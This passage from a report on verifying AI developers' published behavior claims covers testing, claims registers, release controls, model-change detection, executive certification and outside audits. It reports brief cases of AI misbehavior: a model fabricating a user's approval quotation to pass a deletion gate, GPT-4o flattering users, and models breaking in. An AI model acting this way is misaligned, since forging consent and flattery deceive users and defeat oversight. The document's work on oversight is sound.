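Ordinary testing can check a claim that an assistant "usually" asks before deleting files. The developer should first define "usually" as a rate, because a customer would hardly be satisfied with an assistant that asked six times out of ten. It should then count only cases where the rule applies, because an assistant that deletes files in one conversation in a thousand, and never asks, still complies in 99.9% of all conversations. Suppose the developer randomly samples 400 deletions from real use and finds that the assistant asked first in 388. That is 97%, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points, which supports a claim of "at least 95% of the time" if people have checked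 the grading.

The developer should also look for groups of cases in which the claim fails. An assistant with a 97% average may still almost never ask in very long sessions, or in languages other than English. GPT-4o's results on self-harm, for example, were perfect on single prompts but much worse in longer conversations.

Passing any number of tests can't prove that a model never does something, and a single confirmed violation disproves the claim. Better evidence would come from the design of the product. If the software can't delete a file until the user clicks a button, the claim no longer depends on the model's good behavior, and an engineer can check it by inspecting the code and trying to get around the restriction. This only works if the model can't give the approval itself. In one case from Anthropic's internal monitoring, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and Fable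 5.1 supplied a quotation that the user had never written.

Software can't reliably enforce many important rules. To stop a model from flattering people or encouraging a delusion, it would first have to recognize the flattery or the delusion. For such rules, a developer can keep "should never" in the spec and publish the evidence next to it, for example that version 5.1 had no violations in 3,000 varied tests, which rules out rates above about 0.1% in similar conversations. Customers could then decide whether that was good enough. The developer would have to start the count again after any update that might affect the behavior.

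## Controlling releases so that the text and the system change together

After each update, a developer has to identify and retest the published claims that the update might have made false. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have each described parts of a process for this, mostly after something went wrong. A complete process would start with a list of the company's public claims.

### A register of public claims

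The register would contain every sentence about the company's models that a customer, regulator or investor might rely on, whether from the spec, a system card or an advertisement. Each entry needs an owner, a named person who can get the sentence changed and object to a release. It also needs evidence and a note of what would make that evidence out of date. The entries below are invented.

| Public sentence | Owner | Evidence on file | What makes the evidence out of date |
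|---|---|---|---|
| "Our assistant asks before deleting a file at least 95% of the time." | Head of the assistant product | It asked before 388 of 400 sampled deletions, version 5.1 | New weights, system prompt or file permissions |
| "We train our models to follow this document." | Head of training | Training records for the current model | A new training run |
| "Outside experts test every new model before we release it." | Head of safety testing | A signed report for each model | The next model |
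| "We want our assistant to tell users the truth." | Editor of the spec | The decision to adopt the rule, and instructions to training staff | A decision to train for something else |

The register should also record everywhere a sentence appears, because a company that corrects its spec but leaves the same claim in a sales presentation is still making the claim.

OpenAI's published process mainly covers the text of its Model Spec. In March 2026, OpenAI explained that anyone at the company can propose a change to the Spec and that a broad group from different departments approves the final version. It said changes usually come from public feedback, problems staff notice in development and testing, new policies, and new capabilities or products. It did not mention a rule requiring someone to check the Spec before each model update.

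### Which changes need a retest

New weights can change any behavior, so they require the full set of tests. For a system prompt edit, testers can run the old and new prompts on the same conversations and read the ones where the results differ. When a filter or routing rule changes, they also need to test what users get in place of the usual model's response, such as answers from the older model that takes over when a filter stops Claude Fable 5.1. The company should also test the model when the text changes. For example, if it adds a rule to its spec, it should check whether the current model follows the rule and publish the result with it.

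Testers should evaluate all the changes in a release together. OpenAI concluded that several parts of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o had each looked beneficial alone but may have combined to make the model flatter users.

### Deciding what blocks a release

Before that update, OpenAI checked new models with automated tests, hands-on sessions with expert testers, safety tests and a trial on a small number of users. The safety tests could block a release, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to block releases, and it had no release test for flattery. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the model anyway because the trial users liked it.

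OpenAI then promised to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect measurements or testers' impressions. This was sensible, since the testers' unease had turned out to be better evidence than the scores. But outsiders can't easily check a rule that depends on impressions, so a company should also set numerical thresholds before it sees the results.

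Suppose a model complies with its spec 87% of the time, as GPT-5.4 Thinking did on OpenAI's 596 prompts, and the company blocks any update that scores below 85%. If testers use fresh prompts each time, an update that changes nothing will fail about 7% of the time by chance. An update that really lowers compliance to 84% will pass about a quarter of the time. With ten times as many prompts, the harmless update would almost never fail, and the harmful one would pass only about 2% of the time.

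An average can also hide a serious new fault, so the most important rules need their own thresholds. Chan suggests, for example, that violating the ban on sexual content involving minors might call for a faster investigation than failing to express uncertainty. Guo and Wolfe present OpenAI's Model Spec Evals as a complement to the more detailed tests that already inform the company's release decisions, and they don't describe a score that would block a release.

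When an update fails the test for a published claim, the company can fix the system or change the claim. OpenAI allows itself the same choice and treats training that conflicts with its Model Spec as "a serious bug". Changing the text is usually quicker, so a company in a hurry will be tempted to do that every time. One safeguard would be to have the claim's owner approve any rewrite, rather than the manager waiting to release the product. The changelog could also give the test result that led to the rewrite.

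### Rollout, monitoring and correction

Tests will miss some faults, so a company should release an update to a small share of users first and keep the old version ready. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the old GPT-4o. The night before the rollback began, it edited the system prompt to reduce the model's flattery quickly. This edit also changed the deployed system, so under a strict process staff would have logged it and tested it afterwards.

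A gradual release helps only if staff measure the right thing, and users' approval was the wrong way to detect flattery. Staff should therefore check the registered claims directly, for example by sampling file deletions and counting how often the assistant asked first. Records of which users had which version would also let staff connect a complaint to a change.

If a claim has become false, the last step is to publish a dated correction. It should quote the false sentence, name the affected versions, give the start and end dates of the error, and appear everywhere the sentence did. OpenAI admitted that it hadn't announced the GPT-4o update in advance and that its release notes lacked detail. It promised to announce even subtle updates and to explain the known limitations of each.

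### A system prompt edit from request to public notice

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, 2026, describes one edit from beginning to end. Claude Opus 4.7, then about to launch, tended to write much more than the previous model. To shorten its output, staff preparing Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, for the launch added a line to the system prompt. The line limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task required more detail.

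With a claims register, staff would first have looked for public claims that the edit could affect. These would obviously include any claim about how well Claude Code writes software. Less obviously, the edit could affect a promise that the assistant explains itself before a risky step, because 25 words leave little room to describe what it is about to delete. The owners of those claims would then have chosen the tests.

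Anthropic tested the edit for several weeks, found no decline in those tests, and released it with Opus 4.7 on April 16. The limits also affected two older models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, although the wordiness was a quirk of Opus 4.7.

By then users had been complaining about Claude Code for more than a month because of two earlier changes. On March 4 Anthropic had lowered the assistant's default reasoning effort, and on March 26 it had introduced a bug that made Claude forget its earlier reasoning. The changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general decline, and at first Anthropic couldn't reproduce the problems. While investigating, staff removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus models. Anthropic removed the word limits on April 20, four days after releasing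 them, and published its explanation three days later.

The notice quotes the edit, lists the affected models, gives the dates and makes clear that customers using Anthropic's API were unaffected. It doesn't cover whether the edit made any published score or promise wrong for those four days, which a claims register would have shown.

Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to limit edits meant for one model to that model. It also promised a waiting period and a gradual rollout for changes that might make Claude less intelligent. These controls would probably have caught the word limits, since a broader set of tests did catch them. But Anthropic describes the controls mainly as protection for the quality of Claude's work, so it is unclear whether they would stop an edit that improved Claude's programming but made it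 less honest.

### Published prompts and changelogs

xAI promised stricter control of its prompts after an earlier Grok failure, in May 2025, when someone got around its review process and changed how the chatbot answered on a political topic. According to IT-Online, the company said it would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, stop employees from editing them without review, and have a team watch for bad answers around the clock.

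Two months later, Grok made antisemitic comments. xAI partly blamed a line in the prompt about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison noticed that this line was missing from the prompt history xAI had published. The company was updating that history by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it goes into use. A still safer design would have the live product load its prompt from the public file, so nobody could change one without the other.

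Other developers publish less. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed nothing about the system prompts of their most advanced models. Anthropic publishes dated entries for Claude, but according to its *System prompts* page, the entries for current models show only one version, used in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with web search use other versions that Anthropic doesn't publish there. Readers can learn from the entries that something changed, but they can't assume the published prompt applies to their own conversation.

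### Chan's proposals for public reporting

Most of the process described so far happens inside the company, but Chan wants developers to publish much more of the results. A system card would report a test for every behavior in the spec or explain why there isn't one. Chan cites a gap in the GPT-5.3-Codex card, which discusses destructive actions but includes no clear test of whether the model pauses for approval when it should.

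After release, the developer would publish results from actual use in regular reports, updates to the card or a live dashboard. It would also compile significant violations in one place, with the severity of each, how the company investigated and fixed it, and what it changed to prevent another. Each rule in the spec could link to the incidents in which a model broke it. Chan also suggests that the safety framework make a designated employee responsible for adherence. OpenAI's broad approval process may well produce a better text, but its account doesn't name anyone responsible for making sure the text and the models match.

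One objection to disclosure is that training methods are commercially valuable and a list of what a company monitors could help attackers avoid detection. Chan replies that companies can redact what they publish, but concedes that the problem is unsolved. Publishing results usually reveals less than publishing methods, though attackers could still target a safety rule on which the model scored low.

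Cost is another obstacle, especially for a company whose competitors don't take the same measures. Chan argues that developers who announce their plans can coordinate on expensive measures, and that customers in areas such as health care may prefer a supplier with evidence. An announcement doesn't bind anyone, so the argument about customers seems stronger. A claims register would also reduce the cost, because staff could retest only the claims a change might affect.

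The published figures may also be hard to interpret, as adherence scores generally are. Chan adds that a low score can reflect a difficult rule rather than a lack of effort. Most people might find the list of violations more useful than the percentages, because it would help them judge whether an incident was isolated.

Chan worries that developers who have to publish scores will make their rules vaguer or leave out the hard ones. Chan suggests that they could still work on those behaviors privately and describe them publicly once they succeed. That would avoid some embarrassing scores, but the public would no longer see the aims that developers find most difficult.

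### Checking which system is running

A developer that publishes all this could still be mistaken or dishonest about which system its users get. Several methods can help outsiders tell whether users are still getting the system that somebody tested, though none of them measures whether that system follows its spec.

The easiest way to check whether a deployed system has changed is to read its version identifier. Many providers offer a model under a fixed name, such as the GPT-4o version dated August 6, 2024, and customers expect it to stay the same. But the name is only the provider's claim about what is running. It also usually identifies just the weights, so the provider may change the system prompt or a filter without changing the name. A more useful identifier would change whenever any part of the deployed system did.

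Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tested whether models change while their names stay the same. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 model services from ten providers and recorded the probabilities each model gave to the most likely first words of its reply. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages over time. They found 37 suspected changes, none among OpenAI's 19 services. All but three involved open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies host. When the researchers asked four providers about suspected changes, two declined to give details and two didn't reply.

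This method costs about 14 cents a year per service and can detect a single step of additional training. But only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities. A provider could also recognize the one-letter message and send it to the old model.

An independent monitor might have helped Anthropic in 2025, when infrastructure bugs made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone detected them, at one point affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites that case and offers a test that needs only the model's text output. The test uses prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to start its answer with either of two words. With randomness set to its minimum, a model normally starts its answer to a prompt the same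 way every time, but on these prompts it switches between the two words. Even a tiny change to the model can make one word more likely and stop the switching. For most commercial services, finding such prompts took fewer than 1,500 requests. The test doesn't reveal what changed, and *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) notes that testers may need to find new prompts after each change.

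Both of these methods compare a service with its own past, but a customer who buys access through a reseller can also compare the reseller's service with the developer's own. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) do this by asking a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colors, because models differ in which items they pick most often. Their test uses five questions, each asked 50 times, and costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models they priced. It reliably distinguished 16 models, including closely related ones.

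The test also often raised an alarm when only the system prompt or a setting had changed and the model was the same. With GPT-6 Sol, the larger changes, such as giving the model a persona, raised an alarm every time. These are false alarms for someone checking whether a reseller has swapped models, but they are useful to someone checking whether the deployed system is still the documented one. The test doesn't show whether the model, the system prompt or a setting changed.

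A dishonest provider can make detection harder by using a cheaper model for only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that when 20% of answers came from a compressed version of the model, a standard comparison of texts did no better than chance. *API-TAIL* (2026) improves on this by looking for individual answers that the claimed model would have been very unlikely to write. With 200 requests and less than 16 cents in fees, it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 setups, but in one of the other three it never did. Among 26 honest services, the highest false alarm rate was about 7%. The method can't be used on Claude or GPT-6 because the tester needs a copy of the claimed model's weights.

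These tests are least able to detect a substitution made by the developer itself. Outsiders have no independent copy of a closed model, so if the developer served something other than the documented model from the first day, a comparison with its own service would show nothing wrong.

Hardware-signed attestation could let users check which model a server has loaded. When the server starts, a special chip computes a hash of the software and weights being loaded, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. The chip signs the hash with a key from its manufacturer. A user's software then checks the signature and compares the hash with an approved one. A match shows that the server loaded the approved files. The public couldn't inspect secret weights this way, but could confirm that they were the ones an auditor had tested.

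Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on a small model running on one Nvidia chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, total output fell by 2.9% and the wait for the first word rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. Zero-knowledge proofs rely only on mathematics, so no one would have to trust the chip's maker. But Chauvin and Le Merrer's team note that such a proof takes several minutes for a fairly small model, which is far too slow for a chatbot.

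Attestation works only if the provider agrees to it and someone trustworthy keeps the list of approved hashes. It also covers only the parts the company includes, so if the filters or the routing software run on a separate server without attestation, the company can change them without affecting the signed hash.

Chan suggests that developers plan to attest their system prompts, so that outsiders can verify that the prompt in use matches the published one. Attestation could have exposed the line missing from xAI's prompt history as soon as the altered prompt went live. Anthropic would first have to publish the versions of Claude's prompt that it currently leaves out.

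## Officer certification and what it would mean for model behavior

A company can keep a claims register and test every release without making any executive personally answerable for a false claim. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has assigned that responsibility for financial reports since 2002 by requiring the chief executive and finance chief of every listed company to certify each quarterly and annual report. The certification covers anything an AI developer writes about its models in those reports, but not a model spec on its website.

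### What executives sign

Congress passed the act in July 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. The bankruptcy put thousands of people in Houston out of work and cost shareholders billions of dollars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hometown Victory for Scrushy* (2005). Executives were already liable for fraud, but a chief executive could blame the accountants and claim not to have known what was in the accounts. Congress wanted to make that excuse harder to use.

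Section 302 of the act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Corporate responsibility for financial reports*, specifies what the two officers must certify. Both state that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission and presents the company's finances fairly. They take responsibility for the controls that bring them material information, and report how well those controls worked when they evaluated them. They also confirm that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in the company's financial controls and any fraud by managers, however small. They must disclose significant changes to the controls as well.

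The SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), the rule that put Section 302 into effect, bars officers from changing any of the certificate's wording. The SEC estimated that certifying would add five hours to the preparation of a foreign company's annual report, and described the work as "reading and thinking critically" about the report.

Section 906 adds criminal penalties. Under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, the same two officers must sign a second statement that the report fully complies with the law and fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who signs knowing that the statement is false faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. For a "willful" false certification, the maximum is 20 years and $5 million. Both offenses require the officer to know that the report falls short, so carelessness isn't enough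 for either, and the section doesn't explain what "willful" adds.

Section 404 requires management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting once a year and an outside auditor to report on that assessment. The U.S. Code's *Commerce and Trade* exempts smaller companies and many recently listed ones from the auditor's report. Anthropic's revenue is too large for either exemption, but SEC rules let a newly listed company leave both the assessment and the auditor's report out of its first annual report. Anthropic's executives will still have to sign the Section 302 and 906 certificates for the annual report due in March 2027, which will cover whatever that report says about Claude.

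### Getting the facts to the people who sign

An executive who knows nothing can truthfully sign a statement "based on my knowledge", so the SEC requires companies to maintain disclosure controls, which are procedures for getting the facts to the people who write and sign public statements. These controls cover a wider range of information than the financial controls in Section 404, because the SEC concluded that Congress wanted officers to certify important non-financial information too. They must also cover reports of sudden events on Form 8-K, even though officers don't certify those. The SEC lets each company design its own controls but recommends a committee to decide what is material and what the company has to disclose.

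A company can break this rule without lying. In May 2019 a journalist told First American, a real estate services company, that one of its applications had exposed more than 800 million images of documents, some containing Social Security numbers. The company issued a press statement that evening and filed a Form 8-K four days later. According to the SEC (2021), the executives responsible for both statements didn't know that the company's security staff had found the flaw months earlier and failed to fix it on schedule. First American paid a penalty of $487,616 without admitting or denying the findings. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake if its testers knew about a fault and the people answering reporters didn't.

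Many companies also use sub-certifications, in which lower-level managers sign internal certificates about the parts of the business they know. The act doesn't require these, but they give the chief executive a basis for signing. For example, a company might claim that its assistant asks before deleting a file at least 95% of the time. The engineer who ran the test would certify that it used the current version of the assistant and the system prompt that users get. The head of the assistant product would certify that nobody had since released a change that might affect the result. If the head of product instead wrote "we changed file permissions on June 3 and have not retested", the chief executive could hardly sign until someone had rerun the test or withdrawn the claim.

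Sub-certifications make it harder for executives to claim ignorance, because they leave a record of what each manager reported. But a chief executive who received a false sub-certificate can also use it to say that a subordinate lied. Sub-certifications offer little protection when the managers take part in the deception.

### Whether certification improved company reports

Researchers have found it hard to isolate the effect of the signatures, because the act also changed auditing, boards and criminal penalties around the same time. The best opportunity came just before the act passed, when the SEC ordered executives at several hundred of the largest companies to swear to their recent reports, in most cases by August 14, 2002. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, compared companies that certified on time with those that didn't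 and found no clear reaction in share prices. Investors seem to have already known which companies' accounts to distrust.

Hirtle (2006) studied the bank holding companies covered by the same order and found that their shares rose slightly when their executives certified. One explanation is that outsiders find a bank's loans hard to value, so they learn more from an executive's certification. If that is right, certification might also be relatively informative about AI developers, whose training records and internal tests outsiders can't see. But the sample was a few dozen banks in one unusual summer.

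The evidence on the quality of companies' accounts is better. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) examined how much companies manipulated their reported profits between 1987 and 2005. Manipulation through accounting judgments, such as estimates of unpaid bills, rose until 2002 and then fell. After the act, companies increasingly adjusted their profits through real decisions instead, such as cutting research spending shortly before the end of a quarter. A developer whose executives had to certify test results might similarly train its models to do well on the tests without improving how they treat users.

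Iliev (2010) studied Section 404 by comparing companies on either side of a cutoff. Companies with more than $75 million of publicly held shares had to comply from late 2004, while slightly smaller ones did not. Iliev found that the section made reported earnings more cautious, but also raised audit fees and on balance lowered the market value of small companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* records complaints about the burden on small and medium-sized companies. The SEC relaxed its requirements in 2007, and in a survey it published in 2009, the average yearly cost for companies that needed the auditor's report had fallen from about $2.9 million to $2.3 million.

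In 2010, Congress permanently exempted companies below the $75 million cutoff from the auditor's part and asked its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to study the effects. The GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013) found that exempt companies were generally more likely than others to have to restate their accounts. This is consistent with auditors catching errors, but exempt companies are also smaller and may have weaker finance departments.

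Coates and Srinivasan (2014) reviewed more than 120 studies of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. They concluded that financial reporting had probably improved since 2002 and that the costs had fallen over time, but that nobody could say with confidence how much of the improvement the act had caused. So the case for copying certification can't rest on a measured effect of the signature alone. The evidence is somewhat stronger for controls that an outsider also checks.

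### The enforcement record

Richard Scrushy was the first chief executive prosecuted under the act. He had founded HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation clinics that overstated its earnings by $2.7 billion. Two other former executives had already pleaded guilty to crimes that included false certification, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2004). At Scrushy's trial, five former finance chiefs testified that he had been involved in the fraud. CBS News' *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted* reported that the jury acquitted him of all 36 counts in June 2005, after 21 days of deliberation.

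Lawyers disagreed about what the verdict meant for the act. One told the Los Angeles Times that it was a "real blow" to what Congress had intended. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, noted that only one of the 36 counts concerned certification, and thought a jury elsewhere would probably have convicted Scrushy, who was popular in Birmingham. Having rejected the fraud charges, the jurors had little reason to find that he had knowingly certified false accounts. Earlier that year, another jury had convicted Bernard Ebbers, the former chief executive of the phone company WorldCom, although he too claimed not to have known about a fraud at his company.

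Even with a signed certificate, prosecutors still have to prove what the executive knew. The SEC can win more easily because civil cases require less proof. It settled its own suit against Scrushy for $81 million and a permanent ban on serving as an officer or director of a public company (SEC, 2007).

The appeals court for California and other western states strengthened the SEC's position in *SEC v. Jensen* (2016). The SEC had accused two former executives of Basin Water, a water-treatment company, of inflating its revenue. The court held that the SEC can sue officers under the certification rule for signing a false certificate, not only for failing to sign one. It also held that a chief executive or finance chief may have to repay bonuses if misconduct at the company leads it to restate its accounts, even if the misconduct was someone else's.

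The SEC has rarely used this power on its own. *Unflexed Muscle* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) argues that the rule covers negligent as well as intentional conduct, but that the agency usually adds false-certification claims to cases that are mainly about fraud. Prosecutors have also struggled to convict individual executives. *The Limits of Individual Prosecutions in Deterring Corporate Fraud* (Buell, 2024) examines more than 100 prosecutions since the 2008 financial crisis and criticizes the common view that the government simply lacks the will to bring them. A certificate for AI models would probably have more effect by leading executives to demand checks before signing than by exposing them to a small chance of prison.

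### Certification in AI legislation

California came close to requiring a signed certificate in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The April 16, 2024 draft of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), required the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify each year under penalty of perjury that the company was complying with the act. The certificate also had to describe the model's hazardous capabilities and assess the risk that the company's safety protocol might not be enough.

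Developers could avoid many of the draft's duties by certifying, again under penalty of perjury, why a model had no hazardous capability. The draft excused a good-faith error if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied. But a developer couldn't rely on a finding of no hazardous capability that ignored foreseeable weaknesses in its tests, including those already identified by another developer of a comparable model. An honest mistake isn't perjury, so only executives who knowingly certified something false risked prosecution.

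The California Legislature removed the perjury clause before passing the bill. The final text still required a statement signed by the same rank of officer every year and within 30 days of a model's first public or commercial use. Legislators also added a useful requirement that the officer describe how he or she had verified compliance, including the materials reviewed, the testing behind the statement and any outside parties relied on. An officer who had only skimmed a summary would have had to admit it or lie. But the bill set no separate penalty for the officer, so the company would have faced most of the consequences of a false statement.

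California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place their duties on the company, and neither appears to require a named executive to certify a model's safety or behavior. The EU's AI Act comes closer for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their providers must draw up a signed declaration that the system conforms to the act, including the signer's name and position. That requirement doesn't cover general-purpose models like GPT-6 or Claude, and is part of the high-risk rules that the European Commission proposed to delay.

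*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026), a preprint, proposes adapting the act's main parts: personal certification, independent audits, an oversight body and internal controls. It argues that AI developers resemble companies before 2002 because they know far more than outsiders, have reasons to exaggerate, and report on themselves without outside verification. The proposal would also require developers to disclose humanlike features that inflate users' trust, and would bar them from shifting blame to an AI by treating it as a legal person.

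The comparison holds well for the information gap between developers and outsiders. But the preprint goes too far in describing executives as free of personal liability for misrepresentation. Albert Saniger faces criminal charges over what he told investors about Nate's AI, although no law required him to sign a certificate. Certification would add most where executives can now avoid liability by staying uninformed, because an officer who must certify the company's controls has to at least find out whether it has any.

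### A draft certificate

A certificate for model behavior could follow the structure of Section 302 in five clauses. The chief executive and the executive who approves model releases would both sign it every quarter.

1. I have reviewed the documents listed in the annex, which describe how our deployed systems behave and how safe they are.
2. To my knowledge, these documents contain no false statement of material fact about those systems and omit nothing that makes them misleading.
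3. We have procedures for checking these documents against the deployed systems and for telling me about any conflict. Our staff tested the procedures this quarter, and the annex gives the results.
4. The annex discloses every significant violation of our published rules that we discovered this quarter, including any that we have since fixed.
5. The annex lists every change since the last certificate, to a document or a deployed system, that could affect a published claim.

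"Material" would include anything important to a reasonable customer or investor. Otherwise an executive could leave out a fault that harmed users but was too small to affect the share price. The company would also have to define "significant violation" before the quarter began. The definition could include, for example, any confirmed breach of a rule about suicide or minors and any measured result below a published figure.

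| Clause | Could an officer know this? | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Documents reviewed | Yes | Dated copies of each document |
| 2. No known material falsehood | Yes, because it covers only what the officer knows | Claims register, current test results and sub-certificates |
| 3. Controls exist and work | Yes | Release records and the results of planted errors |
| 4. Significant violations disclosed | Only those that someone has found | Incident log, monitoring results and user complaints |
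| 5. Changes listed | Yes, if the company records every change | Release records, compared with outsiders' tests |

### What each clause would demand

The review in clause 1 is hard because a developer's claims are spread across a spec, system cards, help pages and advertisements that staff can edit at any time. The officer therefore needs frozen copies. For advertisements and other short texts, the officer could read the claims register instead, provided somebody else had checked that it was complete. The final version of SB 1047 suggests that the officer should also list what he or she read and what a colleague read instead.

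An executive can easily sign clause 2 honestly for most of a model spec, because they know what the company intends. To certify "we train our models to follow this document", they would need a sub-certificate from the head of training, and to certify a test score, they would need the record of the test. Clause 3 matters so much because executives might avoid learning about problems so that they can sign clause 2 more comfortably.

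Staff can test the controls in clause 3 by planting an error. They might add a false sentence to a copy of a product page, or break the file-deletion rule in a version of the assistant that no customer uses, and then count the days until the officer hears about it. At First American, senior executives still hadn't heard about the problem after several months. Staff should also check some recent releases for proof that somebody reviewed the affected claims before each one. Claims may still be false even if the controls pass these tests. Anthropic tested its word limits for Claude Code for several weeks and still missed the decline in quality, so an executive could have truthfully certified that the company had tested the edit.

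Clause 4 covers only violations "that we discovered" because an executive can honestly certify an incomplete list. Anthropic's July 2026 search for break-ins by its models missed a fourth incident, so an executive who had certified the count that month would have made an honest mistake. A later certificate would have to correct the list. The annex should also describe how the company searched for violations, because an empty list from a company that barely monitors its models is weak evidence that no violations occurred.

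A popular assistant will also break some rules too often for the company to list each case. The company could report common, minor violations as rates and describe severe ones individually. If a description would help attackers, the company could state in the public annex that it had withheld an incident and sent the details to its board and auditor.

The list in clause 5 would be long but fairly easy to produce, since OpenAI's release notes already contain much of it. In a certificate, the company would also state which changes staff had tested against the Model Spec. Under clause 4, it would report the accidental cut in GPT-5.2's Extended thinking time if it had classed the broken setting as significant. Outsiders who track changes in a model's answers could sometimes notice when a developer left something off the list.

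A quarterly certificate, like a quarterly report, would come too late for faults as short-lived as GPT-4o's flattery. A developer could also issue a shorter certificate for each major release. In it, the executive who approves the release would confirm that staff have checked the affected claims and list any that failed.

A developer could adopt all this voluntarily. The certificate would then be a public statement, so the FTC could treat a false one as deceptive, and California could sue under SB 53 if it misled people about catastrophic risk. If legislators made certification compulsory, they could follow the act and reserve prison for executives who knowingly lie. A civil penalty would suit an executive who signed clause 3 without having the controls tested, because that failure is easier to prove than a knowing lie.

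### Certifying without an agreed standard

The main objection to copying Sarbanes-Oxley is that model behavior has no agreed standards like those for accounts. American companies prepare their accounts under generally accepted accounting principles, which they didn't write and can't change. Accountants may disagree about an estimate, but they start from the same rules. An AI developer writes its own spec and can change it. Testers also disagree about how to split a spec into rules and whether a given response complies, so the claim "our model follows our spec" has no settled meaning that an executive could certify.

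None of the five clauses requires that sentence. An officer can know whether staff checked the claims before a release, what violations they found and what has changed since the last certificate, even if nobody agrees on how to grade a conversation. If the company publishes a score, clause 2 covers whether the score is real and whether the company described the test fairly, but it doesn't require the officer to defend the test as the right measure of good behavior.

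Since 2002, Sarbanes-Oxley has required officers to certify some statements without a complete rulebook. The SEC applied disclosure controls to non-financial information, for which there are no accounting principles. Officers must also certify that the company's accounts are presented fairly, and the SEC refused to limit this to compliance with accounting principles, because accounts can follow every rule and still mislead investors.

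A developer with excellent procedures and badly behaved models could still sign all five clauses truthfully, provided it disclosed the violations. Customers could at least read the list of violations and choose another supplier. A developer could also shorten the list by making its rules vaguer. Clause 5 would reveal the edit, but readers would have to notice that the new wording was less precise.

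The company would also supply the list. Under Section 404, an independent auditor must examine the controls at most large companies, and the studies of restatements suggest that this requirement may matter more than the executive's signature. An executive's statement that staff planted ten errors and caught nine would be much more convincing if someone outside the company had chosen the errors.

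## Outside auditors, embedded assessors and whistleblowers

An outside checker can study the same evidence as the executive who signs for it, but has no product to launch. In May 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed part of a Risk Report that Anthropic had published in February. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated AI research was very low. METR agreed, but only because of evidence that had appeared since, including results from its own tests. On the report's original evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. Most readers could not have known that the original evidence was weak.

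The value of such a check depends on what the checker can see, who chooses and pays them, and who decides what the public can read. AI companies and their assessors have settled these points by private agreement, and the agreements they made in autumn 2026 differ considerably.

### A proposal for frontier AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", plus an evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor needs deep, secure access to non-public information. The evaluation matters because an audit that only verified claims would favor companies that claimed very little.

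Their audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended AI behavior, poor information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. These risks cover much more of a model spec than California's SB 53 does, although a rule about tone or political balance might still fall outside them.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) because audits differ in how much they can prove. The table's last column applies each level to an invented claim that, at least 95% of the time, an assistant asks before deleting a file.

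| Level | What the level involves | How an auditor might check the claim |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice; the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about one system | Rerun the company's test on the version and system prompt it supplies |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of the whole company | Draw a fresh sample of deletions from usage logs, read the release records and interview the staff who approve updates |
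| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and a wider range of systems and processes; not yet feasible | Confirm independently that the logs are complete and that users get the system the auditor tested |
| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company; not yet feasible | Also rule out forged logs and hidden versions of the assistant |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-2 seems to be the lowest level that is much use for checking a published behavior claim, because at AAL-1 a company could give auditors a version that behaves better than the one its customers use.

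An AI audit can become misleading within days, whereas a financial audit covers a year that has already ended, so later events rarely change its figures. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change, much like evidence in a claims register. Automated monitoring would check for such changes between full audits.

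### METR inside Anthropic

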